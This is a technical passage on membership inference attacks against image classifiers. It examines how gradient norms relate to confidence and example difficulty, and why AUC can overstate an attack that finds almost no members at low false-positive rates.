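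The clear exception is the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, where the gradient attack found about 47% of the correctly classified members at an FPR of 8%, while the confidence attack found about 98% at an FPR of 77%. If one candidate in ten were a member, precision would be about 40% for the gradient attack and 12% for the confidence attack. So gradients can carry information about membership beyond whether the model's answer is right, at least on a network that fits its training set almost perfectly.

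This does not establish that the extra signal is separate from confidence. Among the examples this DenseNet classified correctly, average confidence was 99.96% for members and 94.67% for non-members, the largest gap of the nine models. The average ε was therefore 0.0004 for members and 0.053 for non-members, a ratio of more than 130. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where the gradient attack was close to guessing, the ratio was 1.6. A minority of uncertain non-members may account for much of the DenseNet average, but the factorisation would predict a large difference in gradient norms.

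The two attacks also operate at very different FPRs, so both results could lie on the same ROC curve. However, Rezaei and Liu report that they could lower the FPR of their attacks only by giving up accuracy, which suggests that the confidence attack was in fact weaker. It may have been weaker because confidences of 0.9999 and 0.99999 are almost identical as raw inputs to a model, while the corresponding error vectors differ in length by a factor of ten.

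On the same DenseNet, the input gradients gave an accuracy of 70.2% at an FPR of 6%, almost the same as the parameter gradients. Each kind of gradient is the same error vector multiplied by a different matrix. The shared error vector is the more likely source of the membership signal, since it would be a coincidence if the two matrices carried equally strong signals.

For misclassified examples, the gradient attack's accuracy on DenseNet was 100% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on CIFAR-100, but these figures mean very little because the models misclassified almost no members. The CIFAR-10 model misclassified none, and the CIFAR-100 model misclassified only ten of 50,000, compared with about 1,700 of the 10,000 non-members. An attack can therefore be right about nearly every misclassified example by calling them all non-members. If the attacker has already seen 80% of the data, only about two of the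 ten misclassified members remain to test the attack on.

AlexNet is a better test of the gradient attack on misclassified examples, since it misclassified several thousand members on each dataset. The gradient attack's accuracy on these examples was 61% on CIFAR-10 and 67% on CIFAR-100, compared with 52% and 55% for the confidence attack. Rezaei and Liu's own figures for these two networks therefore contradict their conclusion that gradients leak less than confidence for misclassified examples. The reason may be that the length of the error vector can vary only twofold when the model is wrong, so the features and the logit gradients have more influence on the norm.

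However, a well-trained model misclassifies few of its members. Rezaei and Liu also trained AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet from scratch and ran the confidence attack at different epochs. As the models overfitted, the attack improved on misclassified examples but hardly changed on correctly classified ones. By then, most of the models misclassified only a few members.

### Gradient norms as a measure of difficulty

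An example's difficulty is how badly models do on it when they haven't trained on it. Researchers trying to shrink training sets have used gradient norms to estimate something close to difficulty. Their results are useful here because they scored only members, so membership can't explain any of the variation in the scores.

Paul and colleagues wanted to identify examples that a training set could do without. Their argument is that a small training step on example $i$ changes the loss on example $j$ by at most about $\eta\lVert g_i\rVert\lVert g_j\rVert$, so an example with a small gradient cannot teach the model much about any other example during that step. The paper defines two scores, each averaged over ten training runs:

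- GraNd is the norm of the example's loss gradient.
- EL2N is the length of the error vector, $\lVert p - e_y\rVert$.

Paul and colleagues used EL2N scores from early in training to remove the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without reducing test accuracy. They could remove a quarter of CIFAR-100 with an accuracy drop of at most about 1%. The lowest-scoring images were simple, typical views of their class, and the highest-scoring ones were blurry or had strange angles and backgrounds. When the researchers replaced an image's label with a random one, its EL2N score usually rose.

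A gradient-norm membership test applied to these images would give its highest scores to the typical views and its lowest to the odd ones, even though all are members. It would probably also score an ordinary photograph of a horse that the model had never seen higher than a mislabelled one from the training set.

An ablation in the same paper separates the error vector from the logit gradients. Paul and colleagues tried three scores that ignore the label: the length of the sum of an example's logit gradients, the sum of their squared lengths, and the distance between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution. They removed the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 and retrained. None of the scores did significantly better than removing images at random, whether they computed them before training or at epoch 20. The error on the true label was the part of the gradient that mattered for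 pruning. Membership inference is a different task, and the logit gradients could still contain information about it, but this experiment provides no evidence that their size is useful on its own.

Paul and colleagues originally reported that GraNd also worked before any training, which surprised the paper's reviewers. Kirsch could not reproduce this result, either with the original code updated to newer software or with a new implementation. He traced the discrepancy to a bug in a software library. When the code tried to load the saved network from step 0, the library treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest saved network instead, so the supposedly untrained networks had been trained. Without the bug, GraNd at initialisation was no better than random pruning, and Paul and colleagues corrected the paper.

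The corrected result agrees with the factorisation. An untrained ten-class model gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so the error vector has a length of about 0.95 for every image. Only the size of the features can still vary, and in a linear classifier that is the size of the input. Kirsch found that GraNd at initialisation correlated strongly with the image's pixel norm in all three of his implementations. The gradient norm became a measure of confidence only after some training had made the model more confident about some images than others. GraNd then correlated strongly with EL2N and only weakly with the pixel norm.

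In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared these scores with others, including loss, accuracy and margin averaged over training. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 forty times. A single dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation between examples, and all the scores contributed to it almost equally. The gradient norm therefore largely measured the same difficulty as simpler scores.

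Within a single run, GraNd and EL2N were also closer to each other than either was to the other's average across runs. If a particular network happened to learn an image badly, both scores rose. A membership-inference tester usually has only one trained model, and in that model even the part of the gradient norm that comes from chance differences in training mostly varies with the error vector.

Chance differences between training runs can change the ranking considerably. When Kwok and colleagues averaged scores over one set of five runs and then over another, the median image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images (3% to 10% of the dataset), depending on the score. Scores from a single run would be noisier. Difficult images generally varied more between runs than easy ones.

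Difficulty is also different from memorisation. Paul and colleagues compared EL2N with published memorisation values for 1,015 CIFAR-100 images and found no correlation. Those images are only about 2% of the training set, so a relationship might still exist across the whole set. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the model has memorised an example because its error vector is small.

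### Gradient norms as detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a cat given to a model that reads handwritten digits. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) proposed a method for this called GradNorm, which treats a large gradient norm as a sign that the input is familiar, whereas membership tests look for a small one.

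The signs differ because the losses do. A detector has no true label for a new input, so GradNorm computes the gradient of a loss whose target is a uniform distribution, with a probability of $1/C$ for each class. A confident prediction is far from uniform and has a large gradient. Using the sum of absolute values in the last layer, the score is

$$\left(\sum_k \left|p_k - \tfrac{1}{C}\right|\right)\left(\sum_j |f_j|\right) .$$

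This is the same kind of product as before, with the uniform distribution in place of the true label. Huang and colleagues also tried using the model's most likely class as the label. Familiar inputs then had smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones, as in membership inference, but the two groups' norms overlapped heavily and detection was much worse.

On a large network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, GradNorm had an average AUC of 0.863 over four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.793 for the probability of the most likely class. The output factor in the formula had an AUC of 0.817 on its own, and the feature factor 0.747, so the size of the features added some information beyond the probabilities. Using gradients from every layer lowered the AUC to 0.811.

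In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) tested whether the gradient itself contributed anything. They first used three small image datasets, MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, treating each in turn as the in-distribution set. GradNorm's output factor alone had an average AUC of 0.935, against 0.906 for full GradNorm and 0.926 for the best gradient score they tried. On these datasets, then, a detector can do equally well without computing a gradient. The averages do not show that the output factor is reliably better, because they differ little compared with the variation between pairs of datasets.

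On ImageNet, Igoe and colleagues also found that the feature norm helped. They multiplied it by a score computed directly from the logits and got an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.864 for GradNorm. Both quantities are available from an ordinary prediction, so the detector doesn't need to differentiate the loss.

Igoe and colleagues also tested the common explanation that gradient-based detectors work because a large gradient means the network would have to change its internal features a lot to fit a new input. Rezaei and Liu interpret large gradients similarly. Igoe and colleagues designed a score for which fitting the new input would require a real change in what the network had learned. If the explanation were right, gradients from the whole network should have worked better than those from the last layer. But the whole-network gradients had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.925 for the last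 layer alone.

Later tests of GradNorm give very different results. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that compares 40 detection methods under the same conditions, gives it an AUC of only 0.549 on CIFAR-10 when the unfamiliar images are similar photographs, and 0.576 when they are digits, textures or scenes. On the same tests, the probability of the most likely class gets 0.880 and 0.907. On ImageNet, GradNorm is slightly worse than this baseline for similar images and better for very different ones. But *GradOrth* (2023), which introduces a competing detector, reports an average AUC of 0.930 for GradNorm on CIFAR-10, using the original authors' code.

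The two CIFAR-10 evaluations use different networks, a ResNet-18 in *OpenOOD v1.5* and a DenseNet in *GradOrth*, and partly different sets of unfamiliar images. The images probably do not explain the whole gap, since the lowest of the six AUCs in *GradOrth* is still 0.843. The probability of the most likely class worked well on the ResNet-18, and GradNorm's output factor is closely related to it. The feature factor is therefore the likelier cause of GradNorm's failure on that network, perhaps because unfamiliar images had larger features there.

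The feature factor can influence GradNorm this much because the output factor varies so little. In a ten-class model, the output factor is 1.80 when the most likely class has a probability of 0.999, and between 0.6 and 1.4 when that probability is 0.40. A threefold difference in feature size is enough to cancel that difference. With the true label as the target, the same two probabilities for the true class give error vectors whose lengths differ by a factor of at least 447, which is too large for any plausible difference in feature size to cancel.

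## How can a score with a high AUC identify almost no members?

Suppose a classifier has small gradients on 98% of its members, because training has fitted them, and on 34% of non-members, because those examples are easy to classify. A large gradient is 33 times as common among non-members (66%) as among members (2%), so it is strong evidence that an example was not in the training data. A small gradient is only 2.9 times as common among members as among non-members, so it is weak evidence of membership.

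If half the candidates are members, 97% of the examples with large gradients are non-members, but only 74% of those with small gradients are members. If one candidate in ten is a member, that 74% falls to 24%. The test is good at ruling out membership but poor at confirming it. AUC does not show this difference because it rises as much when non-members move to the bottom of the ranking as when members move to the top.

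### A model with two groups

Let $a$ be the share of members with small gradients and $b$ the share of non-members. Assume that within each group, the gradient norms of members and non-members have the same distribution, so that the exact norm adds nothing once the group is known. AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The member always wins if it has a small gradient and the non-member a large one, which happens with probability $a(1-b)$. If both are in the same group, the member wins half the time. Otherwise it loses. So

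$$\text{AUC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac12\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \frac{1+a-b}{2} .$$

With $a = 0.98$ and $b = 0.34$, the AUC is 0.82.

To keep the FPR below $b$, the tester must put the cutoff somewhere inside the small-gradient group. A cutoff that catches a fraction $t$ of that group's non-members also catches a fraction $t$ of its members, so the FPR is $tb$, the TPR is $ta$, and

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{a}{b}\,\text{FPR} .$$

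At an FPR of 0.01%, the TPR is about 0.03%. In a pool of 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the test correctly identifies about three members and wrongly flags one non-member, although 9,800 members have small gradients. A stricter cutoff reduces true and false positives in the same proportion, so the precision stays at 74%.

The ROC curve consists of two straight lines, one from the origin to an FPR of 34% and a TPR of 98%, and a much flatter one from there to the top right corner. The slope at any point is the frequency of that score among members divided by its frequency among non-members. It is 2.9 on the first line and 0.03 on the second. On ordinary axes the curve looks impressive, because the bend is high up and well to the left of the diagonal, and FPRs below 0.1% occupy only a thousandth of the plot's width. Carlini and colleagues recommend logarithmic axes, which give every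 tenfold change in a rate the same space. On these axes, the curve for the two-group test runs parallel to the line for random guessing at every FPR up to 34%, with a TPR 2.9 times as high.

If the test is reversed, so that 66% of members and 2% of non-members get high scores, the AUC is still 0.82. But a high score is now 33 times as common among members as among non-members, and the precision in an evenly split pool is 97%. The second test is a much greater threat to privacy, even though it has the same AUC and balanced accuracy as the first.

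### The gap attack

The gap attack calls every correctly classified example a member, an idea that Golbari and colleagues trace to a 2018 paper by Yeom and others. Its TPR is therefore the model's training accuracy and its FPR is the test accuracy, so its balanced accuracy is also $(1+a-b)/2$, with training accuracy in place of $a$ and test accuracy in place of $b$. The attack is useless for identifying individual members, because its FPR is 94% on a model with 94% test accuracy.

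Yet right and wrong answers alone can account for much of a test's AUC. Jebreel and Sánchez trained a CIFAR-100 network to a training accuracy of 96.8% and a test accuracy of 69.3%, which would give the gap attack a balanced accuracy of 63.7%. A single cutoff on the network's outputs had an AUC of 69.9%, so about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing could come from whether the answers were correct. Their CIFAR-10 network had accuracies of 99.9% and 93.6%, which would give the gap attack a balanced accuracy of 53.2%, while the single cutoff had an AUC of 60.0%. Differences in confidence must account for more of the AUC there, but at an FPR of 0.1%, the single cutoff identified members no better than guessing on either network, with a TPR of 0.098% on CIFAR-100 and 0.097% on CIFAR-10.

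The gap between a model's training and test accuracy is also a poor guide to how many members a better test could find. Carlini and colleagues trained a range of CIFAR-10 models and attacked them with LiRA. LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% differed a hundredfold between some models with identical gaps.

### The case for low false-positive rates

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the asymmetry with a test based on the loss, which ranks examples in much the same order as the gradient norm. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with the usual precautions against overfitting, and it reached a test accuracy of 92%. Classifying every example with a loss below a cutoff as a member gave a balanced accuracy of 60%. The 1% of examples with the highest losses were all non-members. Only 48% of the 1% with the lowest losses were members, although this is where membership should be most certain under this test.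 That 1% contains about 500 photographs, so the result is within sampling error of the 50% expected from random guessing.

The test did no better than guessing at any FPR below 20%, and its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was zero. The two-group model's curve, by contrast, is above the guessing line even at the lowest FPRs, because the model treats all small-gradient examples alike. In practice, the easiest photographs fill the top of the ranking, and the network would probably classify these with near-total confidence whether or not it had trained on them, so membership barely affects their gradients.

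Carlini and colleagues argue that a membership test succeeds if it reliably identifies even a few people in a sensitive dataset, but not if it is only slightly better than guessing about everybody. They recommend reporting the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or less, along with the whole ROC curve. Spam and malware researchers already evaluate their detectors at low FPRs for similar reasons. Many earlier papers on membership inference instead reported precision and recall, which corresponded to FPRs between 3% and 40%.

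One imaginary attack is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses about the rest. Another is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first exposes particular users. AUC does not reveal this danger either. Carlini and colleagues put the first attack's AUC at about 51%, which seems too high. If the attack finds 0.1% of members without error and ranks all other candidates at random, the formula above with $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0$ gives 50.05%.

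AUC also counts performance at cutoffs that no tester would use. Carlini and colleagues point out that FPRs above 50% contribute more than half of the loss test's AUC. In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues consider even FPRs above 10% irrelevant in practice. In the two-group example, FPRs above 10% contribute 98% of the AUC of 0.82. FPRs below 0.1% can contribute at most 0.001, even if a test finds every member in that range.

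Carlini and colleagues then reran earlier attacks on the same networks, choosing for each attack the cutoff with the highest TPR at the required FPR. The second column shows whether the attack adjusts for how hard each example is, usually by using reference models.

| Attack | Adjusts for each example | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
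|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff on the loss | No | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Neural network trained on reference models' outputs | No | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Change in loss when noise is added to the input | No | 59.4% | 0.0% | 76.9% | 0.0% |
| Modified entropy, one cutoff per class | No | 59.5% | 0.1% | 77.3% | 1.4% |
| Loss, one cutoff per example | Yes | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
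| Loss minus average loss on reference models | Yes | 59.1% | 1.3% | 70.1% | 5.4% |
| Verdicts on outliers only | Yes | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | Yes | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attacks that came before LiRA rank in nearly opposite orders by balanced accuracy and by TPR at a low FPR. The four that ignore how difficult each example is have the highest balanced accuracies on both datasets and the lowest TPRs. The attack on outliers has a balanced accuracy barely above chance because it is designed not to make confident predictions about 90% of the examples, but on CIFAR-10 it finds more members at an FPR of 0.1% than any other earlier attack. LiRA is best on both measures, so they don't always conflict.

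At an FPR of 0.001%, only three of the eight attacks had a TPR on CIFAR-10 that did not round to zero. LiRA reached 2.2%, and the two attacks that compare an example's loss with a cutoff or average specific to that example reached 0.1% each. Versions of the same attack can also have similar AUCs but perform very differently at low FPRs. When Carlini and colleagues varied the quantity that LiRA compares across models, the AUC stayed between 68% and 72%, while the TPR at low FPRs changed by orders of magnitude.

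The balanced accuracies on CIFAR-100 look high partly because the network was so overfitted. It classified all members correctly but only 60% of unseen photographs, so the gap attack would have a balanced accuracy of about 80%, slightly higher than that of the cutoff on the loss.

Golbari and colleagues compared the gradient norm directly with the offline version of LiRA, which uses only reference models trained without the example. The table shows their results. In these experiments, the attacker knew how the target model had been trained, and members and non-members came from the same source. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

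| Dataset | Gradient norm: AUC | Gradient norm: TPR at 0.01% FPR | Offline LiRA: AUC | Offline LiRA: TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.01% | 0.58 | 1.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.01% | 0.81 | 5.88% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.74 | 0.00% | 0.69 | 2.59% |

On all three datasets, the gradient norm has a higher AUC than offline LiRA but finds almost no members. Each model had 25,000 members, and on CIFAR-100 the gradient norm found two or three of them, while offline LiRA found about 1,470 at the same FPR. The gradient norm's AUC of 0.83 on CIFAR-100 is close to that of the two-group example, but its TPR is lower than the 0.03% that example predicts.

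Jebreel and Sánchez found the same reversal on their CIFAR-10 network. Offline LiRA had a lower AUC than the single cutoff (55.6% versus 60.0%), but it found 3.3% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%.

### When ruling out is the task

The best measure depends on which errors are worse. Chen and colleagues use balanced accuracy when false positives and false negatives are equally bad, and TPR at a low FPR when false positives are worse. When false negatives are worse, as in copyright screening or cleaning a dataset, they use the true-negative rate (TNR) at a low false-negative rate (FNR). This is the share of non-members the test rules out while missing very few members, such as one in a thousand.

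A gradient-norm test may be useful for this kind of screening. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 candidate documents are members, and the two-group figures apply. Discarding every document with a large gradient removes 65,340 non-members, along with 20 members. A person or a test that needs more compute then has 34,640 documents to check instead of 100,000. If losing 20 members is too many, the test is much less useful. At an FNR of 0.1%, it rules out only 3.3% of the non-members, because members and non-members with large gradients are as hard to tell apart as those with small ones.

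AUC is a reasonable metric for comparing members and non-members as whole populations, for instance to test whether one training method makes them more alike than another does. It doesn't depend on a choice of cutoff, and it uses every example in the pool. The TPR at a very low FPR is noisier because it depends on a handful of non-members. A survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), concludes that no single metric is enough. It recommends reporting AUC, the TPR at FPRs of 0.1% and 1% where the pool is large enough to estimate it, the cutoffs, and the proportions of members and non-members.

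### What one low-FPR figure leaves out

The TPR at a low FPR is still an average over members, so it can hide one person's complete loss of privacy. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with an absurd training method that outputs only whether one particular person's record was in the training data. That person has no privacy, but in a pool with 25,000 members, a perfect attack on this method identifies only that one member, a TPR of 0.004%. Adding more members would lower the TPR further and make the method look even safer.

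Real models have a milder version of the problem. When Aerni and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with LiRA, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was about 4% over the whole dataset and 99.9% for the most exposed photograph. They propose measuring the attack on canaries, which are examples that an auditor adds to the training data to imitate the most vulnerable records. Using canaries and attacks adapted to each defence, they found about ten times as much leakage in five privacy defences as the original evaluations had.

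False positives are also spread unevenly. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a tester gets an FPR of $\alpha$ by setting a single cutoff at the score that a fraction $\alpha$ of non-members exceed. This controls the average risk across non-members, but their individual risks can differ. In the two-group example with an FPR of 0.1%, non-members with large gradients are never mistaken for members, while those with small gradients, whose records are typical, face a risk of 0.29%.

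Two tests with the same TPR may also find different members. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared LiRA with two other attacks on CIFAR-10 at the same FPR and found very little overlap between the members they detected. Even runs of the same attack that differed only in their random seeds found largely different members. An auditor who relies on one run of the best-scoring attack can therefore miss members that a weaker attack would detect. Wang and colleagues suggest also measuring an attack's coverage and stability over several runs. Combining attacks and runs raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% to five times that of the best single attack.

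Jebreel and Sánchez also found that the set of members LiRA flags at extremely low FPRs changes a great deal between runs, although its ranking of examples by exposure is more stable. However, stability doesn't show that an attack is valid. Once the model is fixed, a cutoff on the loss always flags the same examples, even when they are no more likely to be members than the rest.

The strictest settings are also the hardest for an outsider to reproduce, because an outsider has to take the cutoff from reference models. In Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments, those cutoffs varied much more between models at an FPR of 0.001% than at 0.1%. When one candidate in ten was a member, LiRA's precision at the stricter setting on their best-generalising CIFAR-10 networks averaged 71% with cutoffs from reference models, compared with 100% when they set the cutoff using the target model's own membership labels.

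### Partial AUC

Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a maximum FPR, $f$. Dividing it by $f$ gives the average TPR over that range:

$$\frac{1}{f}\int_0^{f} \text{TPR}\; d(\text{FPR}) .$$

The area under only the low-FPR part of the ROC curve ignores cutoffs that no tester would use, and it depends less on a few non-members than the TPR at a single point does. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025), which studies attackers who have no data from some of the classes they must judge, reports the area up to an FPR of 5% as a middle ground. There, an attack that predicts a separate cutoff for each example clearly performs best at low FPRs, but no attack consistently has the highest full AUC.

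The table compares the measures on three invented tests. The first is the two-group test, and the second is its reverse. The third finds 10% of members with no false positives and ranks all other candidates at random.

| Measure | Rules examples out | Rules examples in | Certain about 10% of members | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Average TPR up to 5% FPR | 7.2% | 53% | 12% | 2.5% |
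| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.29% | 3.3% | 10.1% | 0.1% |
| TPR at 0.01% FPR | 0.03% | 0.33% | 10.0% | 0.01% |
| TNR at 0.1% FNR | 3.3% | 0.29% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

With a maximum FPR of 5%, partial AUC separates the first two tests, which full AUC can't do. But it still ranks the second test above the third, although the third finds three times as many members at an FPR of 0.1%. Almost all of the range up to 5% lies above 0.1%, so the average TPR mostly reflects cutoffs too lenient for an accusation. With a maximum of 0.1%, the three tests' average TPRs are 0.14%, 1.7% and 10%, and the third test ranks first. Partial AUC therefore suits an evaluation only if its upper limit is an FPR the tester could accept in use.

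## What happens when the non-members come from other datasets?

Most of the results so far come from random splits of one dataset. An outside auditor, however, might have photographs from many sources and know only that a developer trained on some of them. Most of the non-members could then come from sources the developer never used.

In a random split, hard and easy examples are about equally common among members and non-members. Differences in difficulty are then noise. They spread out the scores of both groups, which makes the effect of training harder to see, but they favour neither group except by chance. If the non-members come from another dataset, they may be harder for the model on average. Difficulty is then a confounder, because it is related to both membership and the score. A score that measures only difficulty will separate the groups even if training had no effect on the members'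 scores.

If difficulty is only noise, removing it should raise the AUC. Watson, Guo and colleagues tried this on random splits in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021). They subtracted each example's score on a reference model from its original score. On CIFAR-10, the gradient norm's AUC rose from 0.678 to 0.787. It also rose on their other datasets except ImageNet, where it fell from 0.540 to 0.511.

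Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, define memorisation as the causal effect of including an example in the training set. Let $S(1)$ be an example's score if the model trains on it, and $S(0)$ its score if the model does not. The difference between the average scores of members and non-members is then

$$\underbrace{E[S(1)-S(0)\mid \text{member}]}_{\text{effect of training}} \;+\; \underbrace{E[S(0)\mid \text{member}]-E[S(0)\mid \text{non-member}]}_{\text{difference between the groups}} .$$

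A random split works like a randomised medical trial with training as the treatment, so the groups' average difference is zero apart from the effect of training. A pool that includes non-members from other datasets is more like an observational study, where that difference can have any size and either sign.

Even and colleagues simulated this with a linear regression trained under differential privacy, so a membership test had almost nothing to detect. A test based on the loss had an AUC of 0.503 when the non-members came from the same distribution as the members, and 0.616 when they came from a shifted one. Confounding from the shift therefore explains almost all of the test's advantage over guessing in the second case.

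### One score, two pools

Golbari and colleagues' gradient-norm results in the previous section come from a matched pool of 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members from the same dataset. They also used a mixed pool of 80,000 images: 25,000 members, 5,000 non-members from the same dataset, and 50,000 images from other collections, such as OpenImages and the ImageNet photographs in CINIC-10. The table gives their reported AUCs.

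| Dataset | Loss gradient, matched pool | Loss gradient, mixed pool | Margin gradient, matched pool | Margin gradient, mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

In the mixed setting, the attacker also does not know the model's training recipe, and the proportion of members is lower. But the recipe is not needed to compute the gradient norm, which uses no reference models, and AUC does not depend on the proportion of members. The change in the images must therefore account for the rise in AUC.

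Results from a test that applies one cutoff to the loss confirm this. Golbari and colleagues ran the test with one change at a time. On CINIC-10, its AUC was 0.70 in the matched pool, 0.71 when they hid the training recipe, and 0.71 when they added more non-members from the same dataset, but 0.82 when they added outside images.

Because AUC compares members with non-members in pairs, it is a weighted average over the different kinds of non-member. In the mixed pool, 50,000 of the 55,000 non-members, or 91%, are outside images:

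$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{11}\,\text{AUC}_{\text{same dataset}} + \tfrac{10}{11}\,\text{AUC}_{\text{outside}} .$$

For CIFAR-10, the total AUC is 0.81. If the AUC against non-members from the same dataset stays at 0.61, the AUC against outside images must be about 0.83. This value is calculated from the published figures because Golbari and colleagues do not report the two parts separately. It is slightly inexact because their rank-based score depends on the other images in the pool. Any AUC from 0.5 to 1 against the same-dataset non-members would put the AUC against outside images between 0.79 and 0.84.

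The AUC on the mixed pool is 0.31 higher than guessing would give. By the same calculation, about 0.01 of this comes from comparing members with CIFAR-10 non-members, and the other 0.30 comes from comparing them with images from other datasets.

Training accounts for some of that 0.30, because it shrinks the members' gradients whichever non-members an evaluator uses. The evaluator could isolate the difference between datasets by comparing the 5,000 CIFAR-10 non-members with the outside images. The model trained on neither group, so membership could not explain an AUC above 0.5. Golbari and colleagues do not report this comparison. If the scores in all three groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, the comparison would give an AUC of about 0.75.

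*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check that compares the training set of one audio dataset with that of another. The AUCs were near-perfect even though all the samples were members. The problem can also arise within a single dataset if its official training and test sets differ. For the speech dataset LibriSpeech, the membership test had an AUC of 0.938, but acoustic features alone reached 0.998 without access to the model.

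### Finding members in the mixed pool

Golbari and colleagues' attack, ImpMIA, scores each candidate by how much its gradient helps reconstruct the model's parameters. On the mixed CIFAR-10 pool, ImpMIA and the loss-gradient norm both have an AUC of 0.81. At an FPR of 0.01%, which allows about five false positives, the gradient norm finds 0.11% of the 25,000 members (about 28) and ImpMIA finds 2.76% (about 690).

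Even the 28 are weak evidence that the gradient norm can detect membership. The two rates imply a precision of about 83%, but a tester who ignored the model and picked CIFAR-10 photographs at random would be right just as often, because 25,000 of the 30,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in the pool are members.

Adding outside images raised the gradient norm's TPR to eleven times the 0.01% it had in the matched pool, but dilution could explain the whole increase. If the outside images never reach the top of the ranking, all the false positives come from the 5,000 CIFAR-10 non-members, and an FPR of 0.01% in the whole pool is an FPR of 0.11% among them. Guessing at random among the CIFAR-10 photographs would then give a TPR of 0.11%. The TPRs on CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, 0.10% and 0.09%, are also close to this.

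Adding outside images can raise a test's AUC while reducing the share of members it finds at a low false-positive rate. Golbari and colleagues also ran the full, online version of LiRA. When they added outside images to the CIFAR-10 pool and changed nothing else, LiRA's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.81, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.01% fell from 5.28% to 1.94%. The reference models had trained on the mixed pool, so they probably matched the target model less closely.

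In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) attacked CIFAR-10 models and replaced a growing share of the non-members with images from CINIC-10. The AUC of a single cutoff on the loss rose as that share grew, but its TPR with no false positives stayed close to zero.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues nevertheless argue that a strong test should rule out every non-member, wherever it comes from. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to sort a particular pool. If unfamiliar images are unlikely to be members, their unfamiliarity is useful evidence. But the resulting AUC is a poor measure of privacy for someone whose record resembles the training data, because it mostly measures how different the sources are. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also warn against removing outside images by discarding low-confidence candidates, since this discards hard members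 too.

### Is the difference confidence?

Golbari and colleagues attribute the gradient norm's high AUC in the mixed pool to the non-members' low confidence. This is plausible, since low confidence lengthens the error vector. The single cutoff on the loss also had an AUC of 0.76 in the mixed CIFAR-10 pool, so most of the separation can be achieved without computing a gradient. However, they do not report a test on members and non-members matched for confidence, which would show how much of the AUC remains.

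Confidence seems to be only part of the explanation. The margin gradient leaves out the error vector, so low confidence cannot raise its AUC as directly as it can raise the loss gradient's. Yet the margin gradient's AUC also rose in the mixed pool, by 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.20 and 0.10 for the loss gradient.

The outside images may also have larger features or logit gradients. Larger features probably made Huang and colleagues' GradNorm fail on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and Golbari and colleagues also attacked ResNet-18 models. Larger gradients on outside images hurt GradNorm but would help a membership test, because the test uses small gradients as a sign of membership.

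### Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

A model can remain confident in its answer when an input is unfamiliar. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. If we keep multiplying an input by larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the highest logit and the others normally grows in proportion to the input. The highest probability then approaches 1.

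The cat, dog and horse classifier behaves this way everywhere because it is linear. It wrongly gave the dog picture with measurements (1, 2) a 73% probability of being a cat. Multiplying the measurements by ten changes the logits to 30, 20 and −30 and raises the probability of cat to 99.995%.

The effect on the gradient norm depends on the label. With the correct label, dog, the norm rises from 2.31 to 31.6, so the enlarged picture looks even less like a member. If the tester does not know the label and uses the model's answer, cat, the norm falls from 0.85 to 0.0014, so the enlarged picture looks almost certain to be a member.

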